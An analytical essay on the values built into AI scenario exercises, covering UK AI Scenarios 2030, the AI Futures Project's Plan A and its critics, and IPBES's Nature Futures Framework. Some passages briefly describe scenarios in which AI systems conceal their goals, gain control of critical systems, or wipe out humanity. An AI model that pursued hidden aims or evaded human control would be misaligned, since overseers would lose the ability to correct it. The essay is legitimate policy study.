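# Whose values should define the desirable futures in AI scenario exercises

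## What is a desirable-future scenario, and where do values enter it?

A scenario is a structured account of how the future could unfold, in words, numbers or both. Military planners and policy analysts took up the method in the 1950s, and companies, governments and environmental scientists have used it since. Scenarios about artificial intelligence are fairly new. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) found 59 computing papers over a decade that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. Of these, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

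Governments, think tanks and small groups of forecasters now publish AI scenarios. Some of these scenarios describe what ought to happen as well as what might happen. A desirable-future scenario presents a particular future as good, so somebody has to decide what "good" means.

### Kinds of scenario

Researchers usually sort scenarios by the question their authors set out to answer. Barnett and colleagues use three questions that Lena Börjeson and her co-authors proposed in 2006: what will happen, what can happen, and how can we reach a specific target?

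Exploratory scenarios describe what can happen. IPBES (2016), the intergovernmental body that assesses knowledge about biodiversity, defines them as representations of different plausible futures, often built on storylines. For example, the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible worlds in 2030. They range from Slow Burn, where AI progress slows and few people lose their jobs, to Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and pursues goals it conceals. The office attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and asks policymakers to test their plans against them.

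In a normative scenario, the authors start from a future they judge desirable and work out how to reach it. IPBES also calls these scenarios target-seeking. One example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which its authors offer as a recommendation. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) until 2040.

A vision describes a desired future without the path to it. IPBES's *Glossary of terms* defines it as the preferred future that its authors, and those who subscribe to it, want to create. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has a vision for AI in which, as *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) summarizes it, intelligence, energy and abundance feed one another until scarcity ends. He opposes stagnation and overregulation, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human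 extinction, puts survival before everything else.

People who write normative scenarios often use backcasting, which means reasoning backwards from a desired future to the steps that would lead there. Participants imagine themselves already living in the future they want, then describe how the world got there. RAND (2025), the American research organisation, published the proceedings of a June 2024 workshop in Washington that applied backcasting, combined with lessons from history, to AI.

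Real exercises mix these. In *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, Kyosovska, Mizsei and colleagues (2025) worked with 21 experts on AI in Europe up to 2045, using both scenario building and backcasting. They produced two futures, one with global coordination, free markets and exponential automation, and the other with a fragmented world, government leadership and slower innovation, which they described as "human-centred". Few people would choose a future that isn't human-centred, so the label favours the second one, even though the structure of the exercise didn't require anyone to say which was better.

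### How values get into a neutral scenario

People who write normative scenarios declare what they want, so readers can argue with them. Exploratory scenarios are harder to argue with because their writers often present them as neutral. The Government Office for Science describes its set of scenarios as science-led, balanced and independent of policy. It is also unusually open about its method, so readers can see which of its choices still involved judgements of good and bad.

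Values enter a scenario through the question it is meant to answer. The office wanted to help British policymakers, so its scenarios, though global in scope, focus on implications for the UK. One troubling feature of the Transformation Economy scenario is that profits largely flow overseas and Britain depends more on the United States. From California, the same flow of profits would look like success. The scenario reflects British interests because the question was what AI would mean for Britain, not because anyone falsified anything.

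The time horizon matters more than it seems to, because someone who cares only about 2030 could rank the same five scenarios differently from someone who cares about 2060. By 2030, Take-Off has brought substantial economic growth and decades of scientific breakthroughs within years. It also has AI systems with hidden aims and significant control over critical systems, which could cause severe harm, much of the worst of it after the scenario ends. Slow Burn describes a fairly calm 2030, followed by a short outlook to 2040 in which a sudden breakthrough might catch institutions off guard.

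The office tracks six variables: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Labour displacement became a separate variable only in the 2026 edition, after peer reviewers commented on the 2023 one. The office acknowledges a "techno-political framing" and names some of the topics it leaves for others to develop, including job satisfaction, loneliness and inequality. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and have less motivation to form human relationships. This appears in one line under adoption, where Slow Burn scores 1, the minimum, so a reader who compared the five futures by their scores would not learn about it.

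The 1-to-5 scale used for each variable doesn't state which direction is good. A 5 on security means that AI systems behave as intended and stay under human control, which nearly everyone would welcome, while a 5 on labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. The office plots all six variables on one radar chart per scenario, where a bigger shape looks like a better result. The text descriptions that accompany the charts treat high scores as good. They call Slow Burn, where most people keep their jobs, "weak in Capability, Adoption and especially Displacement", and describe Transformation Economy's mixed results as "led by Adoption, Security and Displacement". This is almost certainly careless captioning, not a sign that the office favours mass unemployment, but readers may make the same assumption. Giving the six axes equal length also suggests, without argument,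 that the variables matter equally.

The last choice is which endings to use, or which futures to write up at all. In 2023 the office had five variables with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, got down to 13, and had experts vote for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026 it added Augmented Growth, a scenario with entirely new themes in which humans stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. It said this would give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Balance is a reasonable aim, but evidence can't settle how much good news makes a set balanced.

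Values can enter a scenario even when it is meant as a prediction. The AI Futures Project says that *AI 2027*, its month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. The project first wrote one ending, a race. It then wrote a second ending from roughly the same premises because it wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, and this ending went through several iterations. Readers who see a bad ending and a better one will naturally ask how to get the better one, despite the disclaimer.

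Cynthia Selin, who studies how people use ideas of the future, concluded in 2006 that scenarios are "always selective and political", a line Barnett and colleagues quote with approval. But scenarios can be selective without campaigning for a particular future. A department that wants to know whether its pension policy would hold up in five different worlds can learn that from the British set without sharing the outlook of the people who wrote it. A defender of exploratory work would add that offering several futures leaves the judging to the reader. This is true only for the variables the scenarios include, because readers can't apply their own values to things that were left out.

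### The values in a scenario and the values of its makers

The values in a scenario aren't necessarily those of the people who wrote it. *Value archetypes in future scenarios* (Harmáčková, Eisenack and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scenario values from the preferences of the co-designers, meaning everyone who took part in making the scenario. Scenario values are the judgements of good and bad built into a scenario. They shape what the people in the story want, what drives events, and how the characters justify their decisions. For example, a scenario's farmers might prefer a patchwork landscape to an intensively farmed one, while its co-designers might not.

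The clearest evidence that the values in a scenario need not be its writers' own is that one group usually writes several scenarios at once. One office produced both Augmented Growth, where allied governments agree on safety standards, and Take-Off, where governments neglect safety to win an arms race. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five core scenarios with two paths each, for a total of ten endings. Nobody holds ten sets of values, but writers need contrast because similar futures would be useless for testing anything. They therefore imagine societies that want things they themselves may dislike.

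This makes it risky to infer the makers' convictions from any single story. Their convictions probably show up in the whole set, through the range of futures they thought worth writing and which one they labelled hopeful. Harmáčková and colleagues note that a researcher asked in 1977 how the two kinds of value relate, and that hardly anyone had tested the relationship since.

Environmental researchers also distinguish between kinds of value. *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2022) illustrates three of them with a river. People may value the river for the fish they eat, which is instrumental value. They may think the fish should thrive whether or not anyone eats them, which is intrinsic value. Or the river may be part of who they are, the place where their family has always lived, and no other river could replace it. This is relational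 value. A rough way to tell the three apart is to ask what would make up for losing the river, since fish from elsewhere would make up for only the instrumental loss.

Scenario writers use one kind of value far more than the others. Harmáčková and colleagues coded 257 published environmental scenarios and found instrumental values in 97 per cent of them, relational values in 26 per cent and intrinsic values in 25 per cent. (One scenario can contain several kinds.) Values are called plural when no single measure can capture them all. Pascual and colleagues give the standard hard case of a development project that brings jobs but destroys a sacred site, two effects with no common unit. Work raises the same problem in AI futures. Money can replace a lost wage, but it can't obviously replace the relationship between a teacher and a pupil or a nurse and a patient, which the labour displacement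 score doesn't measure.

### What IPBES can and can't teach

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses knowledge about nature for its member governments. Governments founded it in 2012, and it now has 153 members, though the United States has announced that it intends to leave. Experts write its assessments, and government delegates then negotiate the summary until they can approve it. According to IISD's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026), delegates at the February 2026 meeting in Manchester worked for five days on a summary about business and biodiversity. They disagreed over issues including human rights, the consent of Indigenous Peoples and trade-distorting subsidies, but eventually approved the text. The 2022 assessment of the values of nature went through the same process. Close to 100 experts wrote it, drawing on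 more than 13,000 publications, and a plenary of 139 states approved its summary (IPBES, 2022). IPBES has therefore had to state desirable futures for nature on behalf of governments and peoples who disagree about what is desirable, which few people have tried to do for AI. One result is its Nature Futures Framework, which arranges such futures by the kind of value they favour.

The comparison with AI is weak in some places. People have had millennia to work out what rivers and forests mean to them, and a convener can find communities of users with long memories and often with recognised claims. AI has no such communities, because its users are everywhere and have had only a few years. Pascual and colleagues say that people's broad moral principles are fairly stable, while their judgements about particular things in particular contexts are malleable. If so, an AI workshop may partly create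 the opinions it is meant to collect, more than a meeting of villagers about their own river would.

Speed is another difference. IPBES approved the plan for its values assessment in 2016, started work in 2018 and finished in 2022. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and had rewritten all of them by June 2026. One reason it gives is how quickly AI abilities have improved. It cites figures from METR, a group that measures those abilities, showing that the length of software task leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. AI scenarios that took six years to produce would describe outdated technology.

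Millions of farmers, fishers and foresters shape what happens to nature, whereas a handful of large companies dominate the most advanced AI. A shared vision for AI might be easier to act on because so few people need to act, but it might also be easier for those few to ignore or to write themselves.

### Legitimacy, tractability and capture

Scenario exercises differ in who makes the decisions. In an expert-led exercise, specialists choose the question, the storyline and the standard of a good outcome, though they may consult others. In a participatory exercise, people who are not specialists help decide some or all of these. Organisers' labels are not a reliable guide. Kyosovska and colleagues call their scenario building participatory, but all 21 participants were experts, so on this definition the exercise was expert-led. Three tests help compare the two approaches.

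A process and its result are legitimate if those affected have good reason to accept them as fair. Their actual reactions are an unreliable test, because people sometimes applaud a rigged process or reject a decent one.

Tractability is whether a process can finish in time, with a result precise enough to analyse and act on. Openness tends to make a process less tractable. Barnett and colleagues report that workshops take a lot of time and engage participants unevenly, and over 6,000 reviewer comments on the IPBES business assessment required responses. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but five people wrote it, and they could give figures and dates for nearly everything.

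Capture happens when a funder, a convener or an organised interest steers a process towards its own ends. People trying to save wildlife can do this, as can the more obvious suspects, companies with money at stake. Pascual and colleagues give the example of the international conservation movement, which has tended to favour the intrinsic value of biodiversity, as promoted by some of its stakeholders, over the needs of indigenous peoples and local communities.

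## Who has written the AI futures called good, and what do they value?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, probably the most detailed account so far of how advanced AI could go well. The group's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, has two endings. AI wipes out humanity in one, and even the more hopeful one leaves a small group of people in control of superintelligence, and so of nearly everything else. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recalls in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) that critics faulted *AI 2027* for offering no practical path forward; *Plan A* is the group's attempt to provide one.

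### The people behind Plan A

The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Four of them also wrote *AI 2027*. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. This put equity worth millions of dollars at risk but left him free to talk about his safety concerns. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, also wrote some of Plan A. He says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left his name off partly so he could discuss it more freely.

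The authors spent most of a year on the plan. Staff at Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong, spent many months helping them, as one staff member wrote under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised the plan while the team was writing it and after it was published. Andy Masley, another early reader, has no firm view on how hard AI is to control or how it will affect the economy. Once he granted the authors' assumptions, he was surprised how hard it was to find holes in their conclusions.

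Plan A is therefore an expert-led exercise. The announcement mentions no public consultation. After publication the authors answered many comments and conceded some points, but the commenters were mostly readers of the same few forums, and they were responding to a finished story. Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, says the discussion could use more Chinese perspectives, which seems a modest request because the plan can't work without Beijing's consent.

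### The story

Plan A describes how governments could use a deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without a deal, the team expects it in 2030. Alexander explains that the team assumed the United States would make only good choices, while every other country would behave realistically, including by thwarting the Americans when that served its interests.

In the late 2020s a series of frightening AI incidents convinces Washington that it is losing control. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president proposes to China that the two countries regulate AI together. China accepts because it has similar fears and is behind in the race, so a tie would be an improvement. Since neither side trusts the other, they track down nearly all the world's advanced AI chips and move them to data centres where each side can inspect the other's.

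Private companies keep developing AI, under a limit on its abilities that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the governments stop raising the limit, and researchers spend the following years working out how to make AI trustworthy. In 2040 the governments give AI systems the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, and leave everyday policy to human politicians. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, and an epilogue describes how the galaxies are divided up.

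Daily life changes long before that. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who made a podcast episode about the plan with Kokotajlo, report that the economy grows by about 85 per cent in 2032–33 and that a cap limits each country to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs.

To replace the lost wages, the government pays every citizen a dividend, funded by selling permits for computing power. Alexander gives figures of $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Séb Krier, a critic of the plan who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, puts the 2035 payment at $1 million. The notes to an episode of the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, with two of the plan's authors as guests, give a payment of $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. Even on Krier's lower figure, a family of four would receive $4 million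 in 2035.

Other countries join the deal later. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules, and in return they get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. He says including them is a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, since no other country could do much with AI. Rodriguez and Cox describe a more substantial membership that eventually includes every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. They expect that by 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. So a few more countries would gain real influence, while most would get benefits without much say in decisions.

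In the story, American data centres go in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones go in Canada, so that each superpower can easily destroy the other's if the deal collapses. Kyle Corbitt, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, couldn't see Canadian voters accepting this, especially if the reason was that their country was an easy target. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan, as long as the economics work out.

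### What the authors value

Kokotajlo sums up the plan in four principles and argues for each. He wants to gain time by keeping AI research to an ordinary pace. He wants companies to publish how they train their models, because people deserve to know what values go into them. He wants AI spread across many companies and countries, so that no president or small group of chief executives commands an army of artificial geniuses. He also wants the plan to be reversible, with an agreement to destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down. People object to all four principles, but they can argue with the reasons he gives.

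The authors say less about whether people want the future their plan leads to. The plan assumes that superintelligence will eventually arrive, though the date is flexible. If researchers still hadn't solved the safety problem by 2040, the pause could continue indefinitely, and Alexander would happily wait until 2100. The authors also considered a full shutdown of AI development, which they call Plan S, and one of them told a reader that it might be better than Plan A. They recommend against it because they expect any such ban to collapse eventually. That argument is about what governments can sustain, so it doesn't answer people who simply don't want to hand power to machines. One such person, commenting on the LessWrong post *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, finds a handover within about a decade "indescribably abhorrent".

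How much risk to accept is also a value judgement. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan. He likens this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. He may well be right about the alternatives, but most of the people put at risk would have had no part in choosing the plan.

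The story includes very fast growth partly as a forecast and partly as a safety measure. The authors worry that treaties of this kind rarely last more than a decade or two, and that a government that hid 1.5 per cent of the chips could build something dangerous in a bit more than ten years. So they want the world to get what it needs from the deal fairly quickly. Alexander also presents the growth as a selling point. People who hope for double-digit growth in the 2030s get triple digits, and people who hope for a cancer cure by 2050 get it by 2035.

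Kokotajlo estimates that if AI stopped improving today, it would still change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Some people would call that the better future. One commenter under the announcement, who agrees with most of the plan, wants to stop general progress as soon as possible, keep a few narrow uses such as drug development, and let today's AI spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years.

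The same commenter doubts that most people want to live in the world the plan describes, even on $1 million a year. The plan's dividend replaces wages, but not the other things people get from a job. Kokotajlo admits that those are harder to predict. He expects material life to be "pretty great" and the social side to be bewildering, with some changes for the better and some for the worse. Another commenter asks what a person's role would be once qualifications and experience stop being an advantage, and calls this an open question even in a safe, slow scenario. The plan's six authors don't have an answer, and it's hard to see how they could have one for everyone.

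Their main characters are the American and Chinese governments, and they know the American one much better. A reader pointed out that they distinguish the interests of the American president, Congress and the heads of AI companies, but treat China as a single actor. Xi Jinping and his circle would have to sign a treaty that made ordinary Chinese people far richer but reduced their own power, and it isn't obvious that they would want to. Another reader answered that losing the race to the United States would be worse for them.

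Other people's values come in late, at a stage before the handover when people decide what values AI should have. Alexander describes this stage as something between research and debate. He expects each country that has AI to end up either giving it the country's own values or leaving the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs then bargain over the conflicts. This allows for plural values, but only countries with their own AI can include theirs.

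### Critics and replies

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the plan, points out that it explains in detail how two countries could check on each other and cripple each other's computing capacity, but includes almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement short of that. In one scene set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators think this is too dangerous and Chinese regulators don't. The president phones Xi, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. Under the plan, governments generally ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

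The critic asks, "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" and objects that countries sign agreements to stop settling things by contests of strength. World Trade Organization rules, for instance, are meant to produce different results from such contests.

The AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to specify, that muddling through with full transparency would still beat the present situation, and that it would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The critic answered that the gap would discourage governments from signing. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows whether missiles are in the air, whereas with AI the warning would come from a panel of experts who are notorious for disagreeing. An unfinished plan can still be useful, but this one lacks the part that determines whose idea of "unsafe" prevails,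 and until someone supplies it the powerful decide.

A reader commenting on the announcement imagined how the system might work in practice. An American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because a data centre in the ocean is harming the fish. The staff are so busy with complaints of every kind that they react too slowly to a risky new training method. This is a good joke about bureaucracy, but the fish are a distraction only to someone who cares most about catastrophe, and the 50 staff who joined because of them would disagree.

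Surveillance is one of the most common objections. Under the plan, nearly all AI runs in data centres where inspectors can physically tap the traffic, and by the 2030s nearly everything people do would involve AI. Kokotajlo says that ordinary conversations with a chatbot should stay private. *Is it Actually a Deal?* examines how much privacy the plan would provide. The plan allows for zero data retention, meaning that a company keeps no record of what users type, but only up to a limit measured in H100s, a powerful type of AI chip. Full protection covers the equivalent of 100,000 chips and partial protection covers 100 million, while the limit for unprotected use is 100 billion. On those figures, 99.9 per cent of the computing power would come with no guarantee of privacy. Governments could also quietly drop the protections while keeping the inspections.

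The authors replied that surveillance would be worse under any of the rival plans except a full shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would control AI and the public would see less of what they did. They also said that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share, so they could apparently have set the limit higher.

Alexander defended the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares the chip rules to rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which annoy doctors and pharmacists but haven't led to tyranny. He also notes that companies already monitor chats. About a dozen OpenAI staff debated whether to report a user who later killed eight people in Canada. These are good points about tracking chips, but the stronger objection was about who can read what runs on them. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government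 might pass the parts of the plan that concentrate power and skip the parts that spread it.

Krier's objection is broader, and *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) quotes it at length. He says that this kind of preparation "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. He argues that Plan A starts from contested assumptions, such as extremely fast AI adoption across the economy and explosive growth, puts them into a story whose detail makes them seem coherent, and then recommends drastic measures based on them. He thinks it isn't very hard to design a scenario that quietly favours one outcome, and he sees the choice of this particular positive future as a symptom of a monoculture in AI safety. Krier works for a company whose profits the plan would cut, as he jokes himself. That is a reason to check his arguments, but they don't depend on who employs him.

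The authors replied that Krier had it backwards, because Plan A gives the world about ten extra years to experiment with AI and with ways of regulating it, and the results would be public. They said that writing a coherent scenario is very difficult, because ideas they liked kept turning out to contradict one another. They also accused Krier of misrepresenting them, sometimes with reason (they don't propose to nationalise AI companies, for instance), though one commenter found it hard to tell which complaints were about misrepresentation and which were disagreement. They conceded that they should have separated their predictions from their recommendations more clearly, which was also Ngo's main criticism.

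Krier and the authors are partly talking about different things. Ten years of public development would leave a lot of room to experiment with means, such as training methods and safety rules. Alexander adds that people would have time to campaign for the institutions they want, which is an improvement on a secret race. People would have less room to reconsider the goals, because machines are already doing nearly all the work by the middle of the story.

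Much of the disagreement is about facts. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, observed that the critics' position makes sense if AI turns out to be a normal technology but not if superintelligence is close. Mowshowitz reports that Buterin suggested both sides agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, after which everyone would become more open to a slowdown. This is a sensible way to handle differing predictions, but it wouldn't help people who expect the same things as the authors and still don't want to live in the result.

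According to Alexander, Kokotajlo defends the plan as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining programme, he says, voters should ask where that leads and whether it's as good as Plan A. If it isn't, they should demand something better. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a largely admiring critique, reports that Plan A's postscript similarly asks critics to compare the plan with real alternatives and not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy".

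This works well against vagueness. Krier prefers muddling through, and it's reasonable to ask him where that would end. The challenge works less well as a test of values, because a floor is only useful to people who agree on what counts as better. Someone who puts human control or meaningful work above wealth may prefer a much poorer future to Plan A and see no need to beat it on growth. Writing a rival is also a lot of work, since Plan A took six authors most of a year, with months of help from another organisation. Few of the groups most likely to disagree about the ends have the resources for that, so if only a complete plan counts as an answer, most answers will come from people much like those who wrote Plan A.

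### Other futures and rival visions

Some AI scenario exercises do not recommend a future. The UK Government Office for Science, which consulted experts and peer reviewers, states no preference among its five futures, though the captions to its six-axis charts sometimes suggest one.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also drew only on specialists. Its team included people who had done foresight work in the EU, and it consulted its senior fellows and an independent group of AI experts. It also received informal feedback from other scenario projects, including the one behind *AI 2027*, so the people writing these futures review one another's work to some extent. In the abstract, CFG presents its scenarios as a way to inform decisions under deep uncertainty, and it doesn't choose among its ten endings.

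The whole set of scenarios comes from two questions: whether AI speeds up by automating its own research or levels off, and whether one actor or several control it. These are also Plan A's main concerns. A nurse or a farmer might have started from different questions and ended up with different futures to compare. CFG is openly worried about concentrated control and gaps in international coordination, and it recommends building resilience in areas from cybersecurity to public institutions.

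The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, does state a preference. Its *AI Pathways* (2025) describes two hopeful routes to 2035. One relies on Tool AI, systems that do particular jobs for people and don't act as independent agents. The other follows d/acc (decentralised or defensive acceleration), an approach Buterin champions. It focuses on technologies that protect people without concentrating power, such as cryptography, secure hardware and pandemic defences. The institute chose both routes and decided what made them hopeful, so this exercise is also expert-led, but it shows that specialists who want AI to go well don't have to aim for superintelligence.

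Visions differ more once the comparison goes beyond scenario writers. *The Stories We Govern By* compares manifesto-style texts from three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stresses survival, and Andreessen stresses abundance. The third camp is critical scholars, represented by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. These scholars are concerned with harm that AI is doing now, which they trace to existing inequality. The camps disagree about the future, what is wrong with the present, and how much control people have over technology.

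Plan A has something to offer the first two. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that it would work and would rather shut AI development down, but he calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. Alexander addresses Andreessen by name and argues that AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. Mowshowitz notes that many of the objections are symmetrical, since some people find the plan too slow and others too fast, and he takes this as a sign that the authors are doing something right. The symmetry does suggest that the plan is in the middle of the argument about speed, but DAIR's complaint isn't about speed. Alexander expects the plan would end poverty in the 2030s, which doesn't answer people who are asking what AI is doing to them this year.

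## How did IPBES hold several views of a good future at once?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors described one good future for AI and asked their critics for a better one. IPBES's Nature Futures Framework is a triangle with room for many good futures for nature, and IPBES doesn't rank them by where they fall inside it. Researchers spent about six years developing the framework. Indigenous people at two IPBES workshops objected to its triangular shape.

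### From a complaint to a triangle

In February 2016, IPBES's member governments approved the summary of an assessment of scenarios and models. According to IPBES's *Scenarios and models*, more than 80 experts worked on it, drawing on about 1,500 publications. They found that existing scenarios had trouble accommodating different values, norms and aims for conservation. Most large-scale scenarios came from climate research, and they often treated species gains or losses as an end result. IPBES also thinks that scenario builders involved too few outsiders, and so neglected many worldviews and much of what Indigenous peoples and local communities know.

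IPBES set up an expert group to encourage better scenarios, and the group decided to develop only positive futures. Lundquist, Pereira and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Visions for nature and nature's contributions to people for the 21st century*. The group wanted to concentrate on ways forward, and it thought the usual range of scenarios, from good to bad with business as usual in between, could hide some of the routes to a better future. It developed several positive futures because it thought there was no single good one.

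In September 2017 the group brought 73 people from 31 countries to Auckland, New Zealand, for five days. They came from governments, international bodies, non-governmental organisations, universities, companies, and Indigenous and local communities. The organisers wanted a wide range of views on nature, partly to make the process legitimate. They also wanted expertise in subjects from farming to fisheries, so the participants were varied insiders rather than a sample of the public.

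The participants discussed at length how to divide up the work. Some wanted groups that matched the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and others wanted groups based on economic sectors. They eventually chose new themes, because the familiar ones would have reinforced existing divisions. Many of the people who wanted a group on spiritual and other non-material values also wanted one on Indigenous culture, so they formed a single group, with the option of splitting it later. That made seven groups of 7 to 12 people.

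Each group picked three "seeds", promising initiatives that already exist somewhere but haven't spread. The participants asked how different parts of life would change if each seed grew, and drew the answers as a wheel around it. They combined the results into a picture of the future and worked out how today's arrangements could give way to it. Three illustrators drew the discussions, and a dancer helped the groups express their visions.

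In the freshwater group's vision, rivers have legal rights and small renewable plants have replaced hydroelectric dams. The oceans group imagined the high seas closed to fishing, and governments and businesses planning more than 500 years ahead. The prosperity group imagined a world that had dropped GDP growth as its goal and taxed the use of natural resources. The group on cities and countryside combined growing food locally in lived-in landscapes with a rather different idea, using high technology to free up land for wild nature.

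Participants compared the seven visions and found that some stressed the direct use of nature and others its less tangible benefits. Some mixed people and wildlife in the same places, while others kept them apart. Lundquist and colleagues expected to reduce the visions to a smaller set after consultations in 2018 at meetings on biodiversity, sustainable development and business. The process instead produced a triangle for arranging the different visions. Pereira, Davies and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Developing multiscale and integrative nature–people scenarios using the Nature Futures Framework* and called it a boundary object, meaning something that people with different aims can use together without first agreeing on exactly what it means.

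IPBES put a draft of the framework out for review in autumn 2021. In July 2022 its member governments welcomed the progress on it, a milder endorsement than the approval they give to the summary of an assessment. The text they welcomed contained no scenarios, as IPBES's *The Nature Futures Framework* (2023) shows. Scientists were to write those over the following four years. Delegates who disagreed about the best future could all accept the triangle because it did not commit them to a particular one.

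### How the triangle works

Each corner stands for one of the three kinds of value that Pascual and colleagues illustrated with a river. "Nature for nature" puts intrinsic value first, "nature for society" puts instrumental value first, and "nature as culture", which IPBES also calls "one with nature", puts relational value first.

A point inside the triangle stands for a mixture, which can be read as three shares that add up to 100 per cent. For example, a point near the nature for society corner might be 70 per cent instrumental, 20 per cent relational and 10 per cent intrinsic. In a triangle, moving towards one corner always means moving away from at least one of the others.

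The triangle therefore shows what people emphasise, not how well the river is doing. IPBES uses another diagram for that, with one axis for each kind of value. A badly polluted river would score low on all three, and cleaning it up could bring back wild species, edible fish and riverside ceremonies together. Trade-offs appear as a place approaches the best scores it can reach, a limit that IPBES calls the frontier. If a river starts in bad condition, people who disagree about the ideal river may still agree for years about what to do next.

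Only futures inside the triangle count as desirable. Durán, Kuiper and colleagues (2023), in *Bringing the Nature Futures Framework to life*, describe each corner as the most extreme form of one perspective that is still compatible with the other two. Unlimited commercial fishing might feed people, but it falls outside the triangle because it is incompatible with the other two perspectives. Protecting wild nature by eliminating people or their right to have children also falls outside. The team also started from futures that meet the Sustainable Development Goals, limit global warming to 1.5–2°C and halt the loss of habitat.

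Suppose a river valley has a dam, farms, a market town and a community whose ancestors are buried on the bank. At the nature for nature corner, everyone has moved to a dense, high-tech city. The dam has gone, so the river floods freely, and laboratories grow the meat that the farms used to supply. At the nature for society corner, farms still cover much of the valley but waste very little fertiliser. Wetlands clean the water, fishing boats take a calculated catch, and people accept the loss of a few species as long as the river keeps providing what they need.

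At the "nature as culture" corner, the community itself governs the valley, and no reserve keeps anyone off the land. People treat the river as a living system, eat what is in season, and look after the species that matter to their traditions, sometimes at the expense of other species.

A valley in the middle might keep its dam, with wild headwaters above and farms in the lower valley. The dam's operators would release water when fish spawn and when the community holds its ceremonies. Each group would get less than at its own corner but more than at the other two. The three corner futures draw on stories that Durán and colleagues published, but the middle one is a guess at what they might have written. They considered writing a story for the middle but decided against it because the extremes and the two-way mixtures were clearer and easier to compare.

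### Six stories and three debates

The stories came from the IPBES task force that took over from the expert group in 2019. In February 2020 nine of its members met at Shonan Village in Japan, while 24 joined online because of the pandemic. They chose six points on the triangle: the three corners and the middle of each side. They then filled in a table with a column for each point and a row for each of 22 themes, including diet, transport, law and large animals. They worked through one theme at a time across all six futures, then turned each column into a story.

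To see how the stories differed in practice, the team placed them on three debates among conservationists:

- **Land sparing or land sharing.** Sparing means farming intensively on less land and leaving the rest to nature, while sharing means making room for wildlife within farmland.
- **Half Earth or Whole Earth.** Half Earth would protect half the planet, land and sea, from human impact. Whole Earth would tackle the causes of biodiversity loss everywhere.
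- **Green growth or post-growth.** Green growth means that the economy keeps growing while doing less damage. Post-growth means giving up growth as the goal.

| Story | Place on the triangle | Land | Protection | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcology | Nature for nature | Most extreme sparing | Close to Half Earth | Closer to green growth |
| Sharing through Sparing | Between nature for nature and nature for society | Mostly sparing | Most extreme Half Earth | Closer to green growth |
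| Optimising Nature | Nature for society | Sharing | In between | Most extreme green growth |
| Innovative Commons | Between nature for society and nature as culture | Most extreme sharing | Slightly towards Whole Earth | Post-growth |
| Reciprocal Stewardship | Nature as culture | Mostly sharing | Most extreme Whole Earth | Close to post-growth |
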